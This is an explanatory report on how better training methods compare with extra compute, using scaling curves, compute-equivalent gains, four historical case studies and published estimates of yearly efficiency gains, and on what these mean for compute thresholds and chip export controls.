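# What better algorithms mean for compute thresholds, chip export controls and compute overhangs

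## How more compute and better methods each improve AI

Developers improve artificial intelligence (AI) by using more computing power, or "compute", with an existing method, or by finding a method that gets more out of the same compute. Since about 2010, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a leading model has risen roughly fourfold a year. Over the same period, researchers changed much of how models learn, and a given result now takes far fewer operations than it once did.

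Governments base a good deal of AI regulation on compute. Some laws attach duties to a model once its training passes a set number of operations, and export controls restrict who may buy the chips that perform them. If better methods can replace compute, how much these rules still control depends largely on how much compute the methods replace, and on whether they replace as much for small developers as for large ones.

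### Why regulators count compute

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Under chip export controls, a government bans the sale of advanced AI chips to particular countries or requires a licence for it. A compute cap is stricter than a threshold because it forbids a training run or research programme from using more than a set amount of compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses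 a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10^24 operations.

The basic case for compute policies such as thresholds and export controls is that chips are physical. AI development also needs data and algorithms, but anyone can copy those without taking them away from the original owner. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that compute is different. Outsiders can detect large training runs because they need thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a lot of power. Sellers can withhold chips, and officials can count chips and operations. Only a handful of firms can design the chips, manufacture them or build the lithography machines that the factories need.

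*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that a developer can work out how much compute a run will take from the planned size of the model and its dataset. Duties such as protecting the model from theft can therefore begin before the model exists, whereas tests for dangerous capabilities can't be run until there is a model to test. A cloud provider can also confirm how many operations a customer used without seeing the customer's design or data. Cost also rises with compute. At the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, so the burden of a high threshold falls on firms that can afford it.

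Heim and Koessler also argue that developers cannot easily game the measure, because training with less compute produces a less capable model "for a given model architecture and training algorithm". They accept that better algorithms weaken the link between compute and capability, and expect this to happen gradually. Their argument depends heavily on that condition, and judging how heavily requires a way to put better methods and extra compute on the same scale.

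### Training compute and the scaling curve

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Most of these are floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would need roughly 10,000 A100s running for a year, and in practice more, because no data centre keeps its chips fully busy.

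A common rule of thumb for the compute used to train a language model is C ≈ 6·N·D, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text. By this rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations.

The rule covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers then refine the model in post-training, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, in part because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. Reinforcement learning has since become a bigger part of training, so it matters which stages a reported figure includes. The AI company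 Anthropic has stated that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with no more than 10^26 operations, and that total includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

Researchers usually judge pre-training by its loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 3 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens, because e^3 ≈ 20, and this number of tokens is called the "perplexity". Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes loss as a measure of how well the raw pretrained model compresses text, and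 notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. Loss is therefore well suited to comparing pre-training methods, but it is an incomplete measure of finished products because it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning.

For a fixed method, loss falls with compute along a fairly regular line, the method's scaling curve. Its usual form is a power law:

L(C) = E + a·C^(−b)

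L(C) is the loss that the method reaches with training compute C. E is the floor, the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, because text is not perfectly predictable. The floor depends on the dataset, so losses on different datasets are not directly comparable. The coefficient a sets how high the curve lies above the floor, and the exponent b sets how quickly the curve falls.

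In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted this formula to small models that they trained on web text. For a modern Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, they used E = 1.9 and found a = 86.2 and b = 0.093. With these values, the formula gives a loss of about 4.7 at 10^16 operations and about 4.2 at 10^17. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the part of the loss above the floor by 10^(−0.093), or 0.81, so halving that part takes about 1,700 times as much compute.

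Moving along the curve means getting better results by using more compute with the same method. Developers can plan for these gains, but the cost climbs steeply. They pay it because small reductions in loss can matter a good deal in practice. The relationship is uneven, though, and a steady fall in loss sometimes comes with an apparently sudden jump in a particular skill.

### Shifting the curve

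A better method has its own scaling curve and reaches a lower loss with the same compute. "Method" here means everything except the amount of compute, including the model's architecture, the procedure that adjusts its parameters, and the choice and preparation of training data. People often call improvements in method "algorithmic progress", but the research group Epoch AI considers this something of a misnomer because much of the gain may come from better data.

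On a chart with logarithmic scales that plots loss above the floor against compute, a power law is a straight line with slope −b. An improvement that lowers a but leaves b unchanged moves the whole line left by the same distance everywhere (a parallel shift). An improvement that raises b makes the line steeper, so the new method's advantage grows with compute.

Gundlach and colleagues found both patterns. When they reversed four refinements that researchers had added to the Transformer since 2017, the exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089, which is close to a parallel shift. They then fitted a curve for an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and was the dominant design for language modelling before the Transformer. Its exponent was 0.067. At that exponent, halving the loss above the floor takes about 31,000 times as much compute, compared with 1,700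 times for the modern Transformer.

Some improvements fit neither description exactly. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of each increase in compute into a larger model and comparatively little into more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and the amount of text should grow in about equal proportion. Following the earlier advice did little harm at the scales Kaplan's team tested, but the imbalance grew as compute increased, and so did the benefit of correcting it.

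### The compute-equivalent gain

Researchers can measure an improvement in methods by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. Gundlach and colleagues define this gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to reach the result that the old method reaches with compute C. The improvement is scale-invariant if f(C) is the same at every C, and scale-dependent if it changes with C.

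The function follows from the two scaling curves. Let the old method have coefficient a₁ and exponent b₁, the new one a₂ and b₂, with the same floor. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the compute that the new method needs gives

f(C) = (a₁/a₂)^(1/b₂) · C^(1 − b₁/b₂)

If the exponents b₁ and b₂ are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is constant, which is the parallel shift. If the new curve is steeper, b₂ is larger than b₁ and the gain grows with compute. For the step from LSTM to Transformer, the gain grows roughly as C^0.28, based on the fitted exponents.

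Two invented functions illustrate the difference between these cases. The first is f(C) = 10 at every compute level, so a result that took 10^26 operations now takes 10^25. The second is f(C) = (C/10^18)^(1/4), which is nearly as steep as the LSTM-to-Transformer case. Its gain is 1 at 10^18 operations, 10 at 10^22 and 100 at 10^26.

| Operations the old method used (C) | Operations needed with a constant gain of 10 | Growing gain f(C) | Operations needed with the growing gain |
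|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 10^13 | 0.1 | 10^15 |
| 10^18 | 10^17 | 1 | 10^18 |
| 10^22 | 10^21 | 10 | 10^21 |
| 10^26 | 10^25 | 100 | 10^24 |

If developers must report models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the constant improvement lets them build a model that used to require 10^26 with a tenth of the compute, and they don't have to report it. With the growing improvement, they need only a hundredth. A developer that still uses 10^26 operations can instead build, with the constant improvement, a model that used to require 10^27. Epoch AI and others call this larger figure "effective compute", which is the training compute multiplied by the gain.

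When the gain grows with compute, the multiplier also depends on whether it is measured from a run of the old method or the new one. In the second example, the table gives a gain of 100 for a run of 10^26 operations on the old method. A developer who uses 10^26 operations on the new method gets a result that the old method would have needed about 4.6 × 10^28 to match, which is a gain of about 460.

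The ambiguity affects real measurements. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 operations and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10^25. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would take 10^26 operations, so the new methods appear to give a gain of about 3. But if the company had used its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale of 10^25, the result might match only 2.5 × 10^25 operations of the old methods, a gain of 2.5. Davidson argues that part of the gain companies attribute to better methods comes from using them on bigger runs. Published estimates that the compute needed for a given result falls severalfold each year have the same problem.

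The gain can't be given as a number if the old method levels off before it reaches the new method's result, because no amount of compute will make up the difference. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, complicates the measurement in a different way. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT for about 3% of the training compute. That is a more than thirtyfold gain if only DistilBERT's own training is counted, but only someone who already had BERT could achieve it.

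It is still unclear how often the gains from better methods grow with compute, and the direct evidence comes from small runs. When Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs with Transformers, the gain rose from 7.9 at a loss of 3.4 above the floor to 29 at a loss of 2.5. Their LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 operations, about a billionth of the old American reporting threshold. Gains can also shrink with scale. Forethought cites work in which data filtering, the removal of low-quality text from a training set, helped at small amounts of compute and did harm at large ones.

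Who benefits from an invention depends on whether its gain grows with compute. A constant gain of 10 is the same for a university laboratory as for the largest company. With the growing function above, a developer with only 10^20 operations gets a gain of about 4.6, while one with 10^26 gets 460. If gains grow this way, a rule that keeps a developer short of chips would also withhold most of the benefit of the better method, even if the method were public.

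Below 10^18 operations, as in the top row of the table, the growing function is less than 1, so the new method is worse than the old one. A researcher who tested it at 10^14 operations would find that it needed ten times as much compute as the old method, and might well drop it.

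## What made learned methods overtake hand-built ones

A method that does badly on small computers and well on large ones can go unused for decades, then look like a sudden invention when it succeeds. Anyone who argues from past breakthroughs that rules on compute are futile has to distinguish such methods from new inventions that would have run on ordinary hardware. Restricting chips would not have prevented those inventions, but it might have prevented breakthroughs that had to wait for compute to grow.

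The usual examples are crossovers, in which a method that learns from data overtakes one that people built by hand. Four possible crossovers have enough published detail to check: image recognition in 2012, machine translation in 2017, Go between 2015 and 2017, and weather forecasting since 2022.

### Three causes of a crossover

Suppose that both methods follow power laws with the same floor. Above that floor, the hand-built method has error a_h·C^(−b_h) and the learned method has error a_l·C^(−b_l), with b_l the larger exponent. (Some hand-built programs do no training, and for them C is the compute they use while running.) The two curves meet at

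C* = (a_l/a_h)^(1/(b_l − b_h))

The learned method is better than the hand-built one only above C*. Compute may grow past C* without any new idea. Or someone may find an improvement that lowers a_l, which brings C* down to an amount of compute that people already use. Or someone may invent a method with a steeper curve, whose advantage appears only at high compute, so that neither the idea nor the hardware would have been enough alone.

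These causes are hard to separate afterwards, because a small change in either curve moves C* a lot when the curves cross at a shallow angle. With exponents of 0.10 and 0.05, an invention that cuts a_l by 10% lowers the crossing point about eightfold. A historian who saw the learned method overtake the hand-built one after such an invention could credit either the invention or the last eightfold increase in compute.

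To judge whether a learned method won because of more compute, we can ask whether it could have won on hardware from five or ten years earlier. If so, something other than compute was missing. We can also ask whether the older method would have caught up if its users had spent more.

### Image recognition: old ideas on new graphics cards

In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program made an error when the right label was not among its five best guesses. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes the winner, now known as AlexNet. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which fed hand-designed image features into a learned classifier.

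The network trained for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, graphics cards made for video games, and had an error rate of 18.2%. The contest entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on ImageNet's full collection of 15 million images, so it took many times more computation. But the single network would still have won by eight percentage points. A version with about half as many filters, which fitted on one card, had an error rate only 1.2 points higher than the two-card network.

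The basic design, the convolutional network, dated from around 1990, when researchers used it to read handwritten digits. The newer parts mostly made it practical to train a large network. A simpler formula for each artificial neuron let a small test network learn six times faster. "Dropout", which switches off random neurons during training, kept the large network from memorising its examples. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that convolutional networks had until then been "prohibitively expensive to apply in large scale to high-resolution images".

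At full speed, two GTX 580s perform about 1.5 × 10^18 operations in five and a half days. The best gaming card of early 2007 had about a fifth of a GTX 580's speed and a quarter of its memory, so a team with several cards could probably have trained AlexNet in about a month. In 2002 a desktop processor would have needed years. Japan's Earth Simulator, then the world's fastest supercomputer, could have done the same arithmetic in half a day, but researchers with an unproven idea had little chance of getting time on it. They would also have lacked the training data, because the contest's 1.2 million labelled images only became available around 2010.

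The older approach was improving slowly. On the 2010 test images, its best published error rate fell from 28.2% to 25.7% before AlexNet reached 17.0%. Nobody seems to have measured how much extra compute would have improved the older approach, so there is no reliable estimate of the compute-equivalent gain from switching to AlexNet. Growth in compute is the best single explanation for AlexNet's success, but the training tricks also reduced the error at a given level of compute, and the labelled images mattered as much as either.

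### Machine translation: a cheaper design among learned rivals

The Transformer is a weaker example of the crossover from hand-built to learned methods than people often assume, because the systems it beat were also neural networks. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Chen, Firat and colleagues, 2018) describes how neural networks had already replaced the traditional phrase-based translation systems. The Transformer does, however, provide a fairly clean test of how much compute a new design can save.

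A recurrent network such as the LSTM processes words one at a time, whereas a Transformer compares all the words at once, which keeps many processors busy during training. For *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues trained a small Transformer for 12 hours and a large one for three and a half days, on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. They estimated each system's training compute from its training time and the speed of its chips. They measured translation quality in BLEU points, which score overlap with human translations from 0 to 100.

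| System | English–German BLEU | Operations | English–French BLEU | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (recurrent) | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| GNMT, several networks combined | 26.3 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 41.2 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| ConvS2S, several networks combined | 26.4 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 41.3 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Small Transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
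| Large Transformer | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

On English–German translation, the small Transformer beat the best combined system with about a twenty-third of the compute. On English–French, which had eight times as much training text, the small Transformer scored below every rival in the table. The large Transformer beat them all, with about a fiftieth of the compute of the best combined system.

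The older design then caught up, at least at this scale. Chen and colleagues took a recurrent network and added techniques that had arrived with the Transformer or at about the same time, such as a more elaborate attention mechanism and a different way of normalising signals inside the network. Their improved network, RNMT+, scored 28.5 on English–German, against 27.9 for a large Transformer they trained themselves, and 41.0 against 40.7 on English–French. It needed slightly fewer operations per sentence but used 1.7 to 2 times as much chip time, because recurrent networks leave chips partly idle. So a good part of the 2017 margin came from training techniques that any network could adopt. The Transformer's lasting advantage was that it could use more hardware. In *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018), a large Transformer reached 29.3 on English–German after 85 minutes on 16 machines.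 At larger scales the recurrent design probably would have fallen behind, since the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured for the Transformer over the LSTM grew with compute.

At the same efficiency, AlexNet's two graphics cards could have trained the small English–German version of the Transformer in about 12 days. A team could therefore have beaten the 2017 state of the art in 2012, if it had known what to build. It would also have needed the optimiser, normalisation method and type of shortcut connection that Vaswani's team used, which researchers published between 2014 and 2016. For translation, the Transformer improved results at a level of compute that people already used, as we would expect if invention takes little compute.

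### Go: a simpler method with an enormous bill

Before 2015, the best Go programs searched through possible moves using hand-written patterns, and played like strong amateurs. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks that first learned from human games, and it defeated the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and learned only by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee 100–0.

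AlphaGo Zero was simpler in almost every respect, with one network instead of two and no human games or hand-written features. But training it took a lot of compute. The four TPUs (Google's own AI chips) that accounts often mention ran the finished program in its matches. In three days of training, it played 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts around 200 moves, that is 12 years of play, or roughly 1,500 games in progress at any moment. A longer run took 40 days and 29 million games.

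Silver's team also trained a version of the same network to imitate human experts. This version was stronger at first, but the self-taught one was beating it within 24 hours. A laboratory with only enough compute for the first few hours would have concluded that training on human games worked better. This is the clearest of the four cases in which a method needed both an invention and a great deal of compute.

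Still, discarding human knowledge was not the main reason for the leap over the Lee Sedol version. An intermediate program, AlphaGo Master, used the new algorithm and network design but kept human games and features. Master was rated 4,858 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The Lee Sedol version was rated 3,739, and AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 after its 40-day run. In a separate test on a fixed set of games, Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network design each added about 600 points.

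More compute alone would hardly have let the earlier Go programs catch up. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared Go programs since 1990 and found that a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 246 Elo points. Crazy Stone, a leading program of the older kind, rated about 1,900 on a chart from Google DeepMind (2017). At that rate, it would have needed some 30 million times more compute to match the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol. This estimate is probably too low, because the historical rate includes the benefit of better algorithms. It is also uncertain because the two rating scales may not agree.

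The new method soon needed less compute. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) puts DeepMind's follow-up program AlphaZero at 41 TPU-years and a Facebook replication, ELF OpenGo, at 74 years on one Nvidia V100 chip. Wu's program, KataGo, passed ELF after 1.4 V100-years, a fiftyfold reduction. About half of his improvements were general and the rest were specific to Go. With KataGo's methods, fifty of AlexNet's graphics cards might have reached superhuman Go in several months, while with ELF's methods they would have needed about 15 years. So the hardware of 2012 could have supported the breakthrough only with methods that were invented later.

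### Weather forecasting: decades of data and a few weeks of training

Weather centres have long forecast by solving the equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers. In *GraphCast*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict the weather six hours ahead from the current state and the one before it. They fed its predictions back into it to forecast up to ten days ahead. Training took about four weeks on 32 TPUs. GraphCast was more accurate than the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. Part of that lead came from blurring, which reduces a forecast's average error. When Lam and colleagues allowed blurring in both forecasts, GraphCast was still more accurate on 88% of the combinations.

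Learned models soon also beat ECMWF's ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points that shows how uncertain the weather is. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) beat it on 97.4% of 1,320 targets. The cheapest models then became cheaper. *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (Choi and Hong, 2026) describes a model trained for 9.8% of GenCast's cost. It beat the ensemble on 98% of 570 targets and produces a 50-member forecast in 34 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The model in *Learning to Advect* (2026) took about eight days to train on 16 Nvidia H100s.

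By 2026 learned models were part of official forecasting. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that the centre's learned system makes errors 5 to 15% smaller than its physics model's for most variables. The learned system is much better at predicting where tropical cyclones will go, but tends to underestimate their strength. It also uses a coarser grid, 31 kilometres compared with 9, and ECMWF still calls the physics model indispensable for fine detail. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model was predicting storm tracks better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

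GraphCast's training hardware was unremarkable for its time. The run took about five V100-years, whereas Facebook had used 74 V100-years on Go in 2018. A weather centre could have paid for GraphCast's run in 2017, although in 2012 it would have taken a supercomputer. Data were the harder constraint. GraphCast learned from 39 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which only became available in stages from 2017. ECMWF makes ERA5 by combining old observations with a physics model, so GraphCast also relied on a great deal of supercomputing that isn't counted in its training compute. Most learned models also start each forecast from an analysis that a physics-based system produces. *WeatherNext 3*, a newer DeepMind model, reduces this dependence by taking in satellite data directly.

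With more compute, physics models could probably match the accuracy of today's learned models. Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in compute at the US weather agency was associated with a drop of a third of a degree Fahrenheit in its temperature forecast error. In 2017, that error was 3.0 degrees for forecasts three days ahead. If a learned model's errors are 5 to 15% smaller, matching it would take between 3 and 23 times as much compute, or about three to eight years of growth at the agency's historical rate. This estimate is rough because it combines the US agency's trend with ECMWF's error figures and counts some gains from better physics as gains from compute. Learned models would also have improved by then. Lam's team pointed out that they can keep learning from more historical data, which does not improve a physics model.

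### What the search cost

All these figures are for successful runs. Research compute, the compute used in experiments to find a better method, also includes failed runs. None of the teams published a total, but there is some evidence of these experiments. According to the contribution note in the Transformer paper, one author tested "countless model variants". If a hundred variants had each used as much compute as the small model, together they would have used 3.3 × 10^20 operations, 14 times as many as the large model's final run. DeepMind tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings on a network from a preliminary run, after two years of building earlier versions. Researchers had developed convolutional networks for two decades before AlexNet.

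Faster hardware makes this kind of search practical. The Transformer could have run in 2012, but it would have been much harder to find. A hundred 12-hour experiments take 50 days on the eight chips that Vaswani's team used. On AlexNet's two cards, they would take more than three years, and a team whose guesses were still wrong after three years would probably have given up.

The premise that learned methods overtook hand-built ones through inventions that needed little compute is about half right. The winning runs were small by the standards of current law. Even AlphaZero, assuming its chips ran at full speed, used about 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the European Union's threshold, and AlexNet used less than a millionth of the threshold. In translation and weather, researchers could have won some years earlier on existing hardware if they had had the right design and data. AlexNet depended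 more on cheap graphics cards, and self-taught Go took thousands of chips before anyone learned to do it with thirty. There is no evidence in any of the four cases that the search for the method used as little compute as the winning run, and a rule that limited only the size of single training runs would not have restricted most of that search.

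## How fast training methods have improved, and at what scale

The compute needed for a given result falls through single inventions, such as AlexNet and the Transformer, and through a long series of smaller changes. Researchers' estimates of the combined effect range from about a 1.6-fold to a 60-fold reduction a year. Over five years, the lowest rate compounds to a factor of about ten and the highest to nearly 800 million. Legislators who write a number of operations into law could leave it unchanged for some years at the lowest rate, but would have to revise it almost immediately at the highest.

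### Four estimates of the yearly gain

The simplest way to measure progress in training methods is to pick an old result and see how much less computation newer methods need to reproduce it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this by counting the operations needed to train later networks to AlexNet's accuracy on the ImageNet photographs. By 2019 the most efficient, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes through the training photographs, and each pass took half as many operations.

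Hernandez and Brown did not have to extrapolate to get the 44-fold figure, but it depends on how many of AlexNet's training passes they counted. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if they had counted only those, the gain would have been 30-fold. They also think 44 is probably too low as a measure of progress in the field, because AlexNet could do something no earlier program could, and a comparison that starts with AlexNet leaves out the progress that made it possible. In machine translation, they found a 61-fold gain in only three years.

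For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used statistics instead. They collected 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted a formula for the loss:

L = A·N^(−α)·e^(−p·t) + B·D^(−β)·e^(−q·t)

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and t is the time in years. The constants p and q describe how much more effective each parameter and each token becomes as methods improve, and the other letters are constants they estimated from the data. In their preferred fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

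Ho's team got the often-quoted gain of 22,000-fold by extrapolating their trend from 2014 to 2023, and they called the extrapolation naive. No comparison in their dataset showed a gain as large as 10,000-fold. Compounding over nine years also magnifies any error in the rate, so the total ranges from under 200-fold at the slow end of the confidence interval to about 17 million-fold at the fast end. Parker Whitfill also pointed out, according to Epoch AI, that the formula treats all developers in a given year as if they had equally good methods. Correcting for that could make the rate as much as nine times slower.

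*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) based the next estimate on test scores instead of loss. It combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) into one capability scale and modelled capability as k·ln(C) + b, where C is training compute, k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the method. If b rises by Δb in a year, the same capability takes e^(Δb/k) times less compute. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a gain of about sixfold with k = 0.168. But that value of k came from only three families of Meta's Llama models, of four models each. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives a gain of fourfold a year, using the Llama 3.1 family alone gives twentyfold, and the full range is 1 to 50 times a year.

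The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Using models from 2023 to 2025 and a published index that averages their benchmark scores, Scher measured how quickly the smallest training run that reached each level of the index shrank. The weighted average across levels was about 60-fold a year, and the median was 16-fold. He expected 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

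One critic objected that a few inefficiently trained models were driving these results, and named Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. If a developer makes up for mediocre methods with enormous compute, the next developer to reach the same score with ordinary methods will seem to have made a great advance. When Scher recalculated without these two models, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim that they were the main cause. The method is still very sensitive to single models. One level of the index gave 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI mentions that GPT-5 roughly matched xAI's Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute, which compounds to 244 million-fold a year.

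| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on photographs | 1.7 | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard texts | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Position on a scale built from 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Level on an index of benchmark scores | 16 or 60 | 2 to 200 (forecast) |

### Why the estimates differ

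Scher measured catching up, meaning how much less compute a developer needs to reach a level that someone else has already reached. A latecomer can train on text written by a stronger model, or distil that model directly, and the stronger model's training compute doesn't count towards the latecomer's total. Scher deliberately included models trained this way because developers do use existing models to build new ones. Ho's team wanted to relate a model's capability to the compute used in its own final training run, so in 2025 they excluded the distilled models they could identify. Catching up could easily be much faster than progress at the frontier, where developers have no stronger model to learn from. The rate of catching up is more relevant to a government worried about how soon a small company could copy today's leading model.

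Benchmarks and loss also measure different things. A developer can raise a benchmark score considerably by training on data that closely resembles its questions, but this may do little to lower the loss on ordinary text. Newer "reasoning" models produce long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. They score better partly because they use more compute each time someone runs them, and that compute isn't counted as training compute.

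Some researchers care mainly about the compute needed to run models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, studies whether AI systems that do AI research could accelerate progress without additional chips. He starts from an estimate that the compute a finished model needs to reach a given score on a graduate-level science test fell about 3.2-fold a year. He pools this with three estimates from training to get 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. In his simulations, uncertainty about this rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration happens.

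All four estimates in the table give a single rate of progress, which assumes the gain is the same for small and large training runs. In 2025 Ho and colleagues wrote that they had too little data to test that assumption. The 2024 team tried versions of their formula in which the exponents changed over time, and these predicted results outside the fitted data almost as well as the version they chose. The published history of language models therefore fits a constant gain and one that grows with scale about equally well, and researchers need experiments to distinguish the two.

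### Taking the improvements apart

Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of this kind. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. Moving the step that normalises signals inside the network had the largest effect, increasing the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. Going back to an older optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) increased it by a factor of 1.67, and using an older way of encoding word order increased it by a factor of 1.44. The other changes had little effect.

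If these gains were independent, they would multiply and, together with the step from an LSTM to an early Transformer, make the modern Transformer 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM. When Gundlach's team compared the two directly, the gain was 7.9-fold. For the changes since 2017 alone, multiplying gives a 3.55-fold gain, but the direct comparison gave 1.33. The team's explanation is that the parts of a modern network work well together, so putting in a single old part does more damage than that part did in the old network. The size of the shortfall depends on the measurement. Using individual training runs instead of fitted curves, they got 2.7 for the changes since 2017 and 5.9 for the whole step from the LSTM. Multiplying the gains claimed in separate papers would still probably overestimate the total.

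These results are for tiny models, at around 10^15 operations. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with compute because its scaling curve is steeper. Gundlach and colleagues extended both curves to the compute that leading models used in 2017 and estimated a lead of about 77-fold. They then extended the curves to the 2023 level, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, and added estimates for other known improvements.

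| Change | Gain at the 2023 level | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply. The top two changes, both scale-dependent, make up 88% of the total. Most of the 2.6 in the third row comes from an assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models. These divide part of the network into many sub-networks, or "experts", and use only a few of them for each token, so a model can have many more parameters without a proportional rise in compute.

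Gundlach's team calculated the figure for rebalancing by taking the 2022 scaling formula as correct and working out what a developer would lose by following the 2020 advice. According to their equation, switching gives a gain of a factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 operations, 3.7 at the 2023 level and 46 at 10^25. The last figure holds only if a developer would have kept following the 2020 advice however much compute it wasted. In a similar calculation in 2024, Ho and colleagues put the gain at a factor of two to four for the largest models of the time.

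For small training runs the total is far lower. At about 10^15 operations, the 7.9-fold gain from the experiments rises to 76-fold with generous allowances for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens. Gundlach's team estimate that at 10^16 operations a decade of new methods may have given only about a 20-fold gain. Chip performance, at its traditional rate of doubling every two years, grows 32-fold in a decade. A university group that trained small models over this decade may therefore have gained more from faster chips than from better methods, while a company whose training runs kept growing gained thousands-fold from methods alone.

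### The choice of reference method

When gains depend on scale, the yearly rate of progress also depends on which old method researchers compare with. Suppose a company trains a new mixture-of-experts model every year, using the same method but more compute each time. Gundlach and colleagues assume that such a model is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. The company's measured rate of progress is therefore zero per cent a year against the Transformer, but 63% a year against an LSTM, because each model is larger than the last and the lead over the LSTM grows with size.

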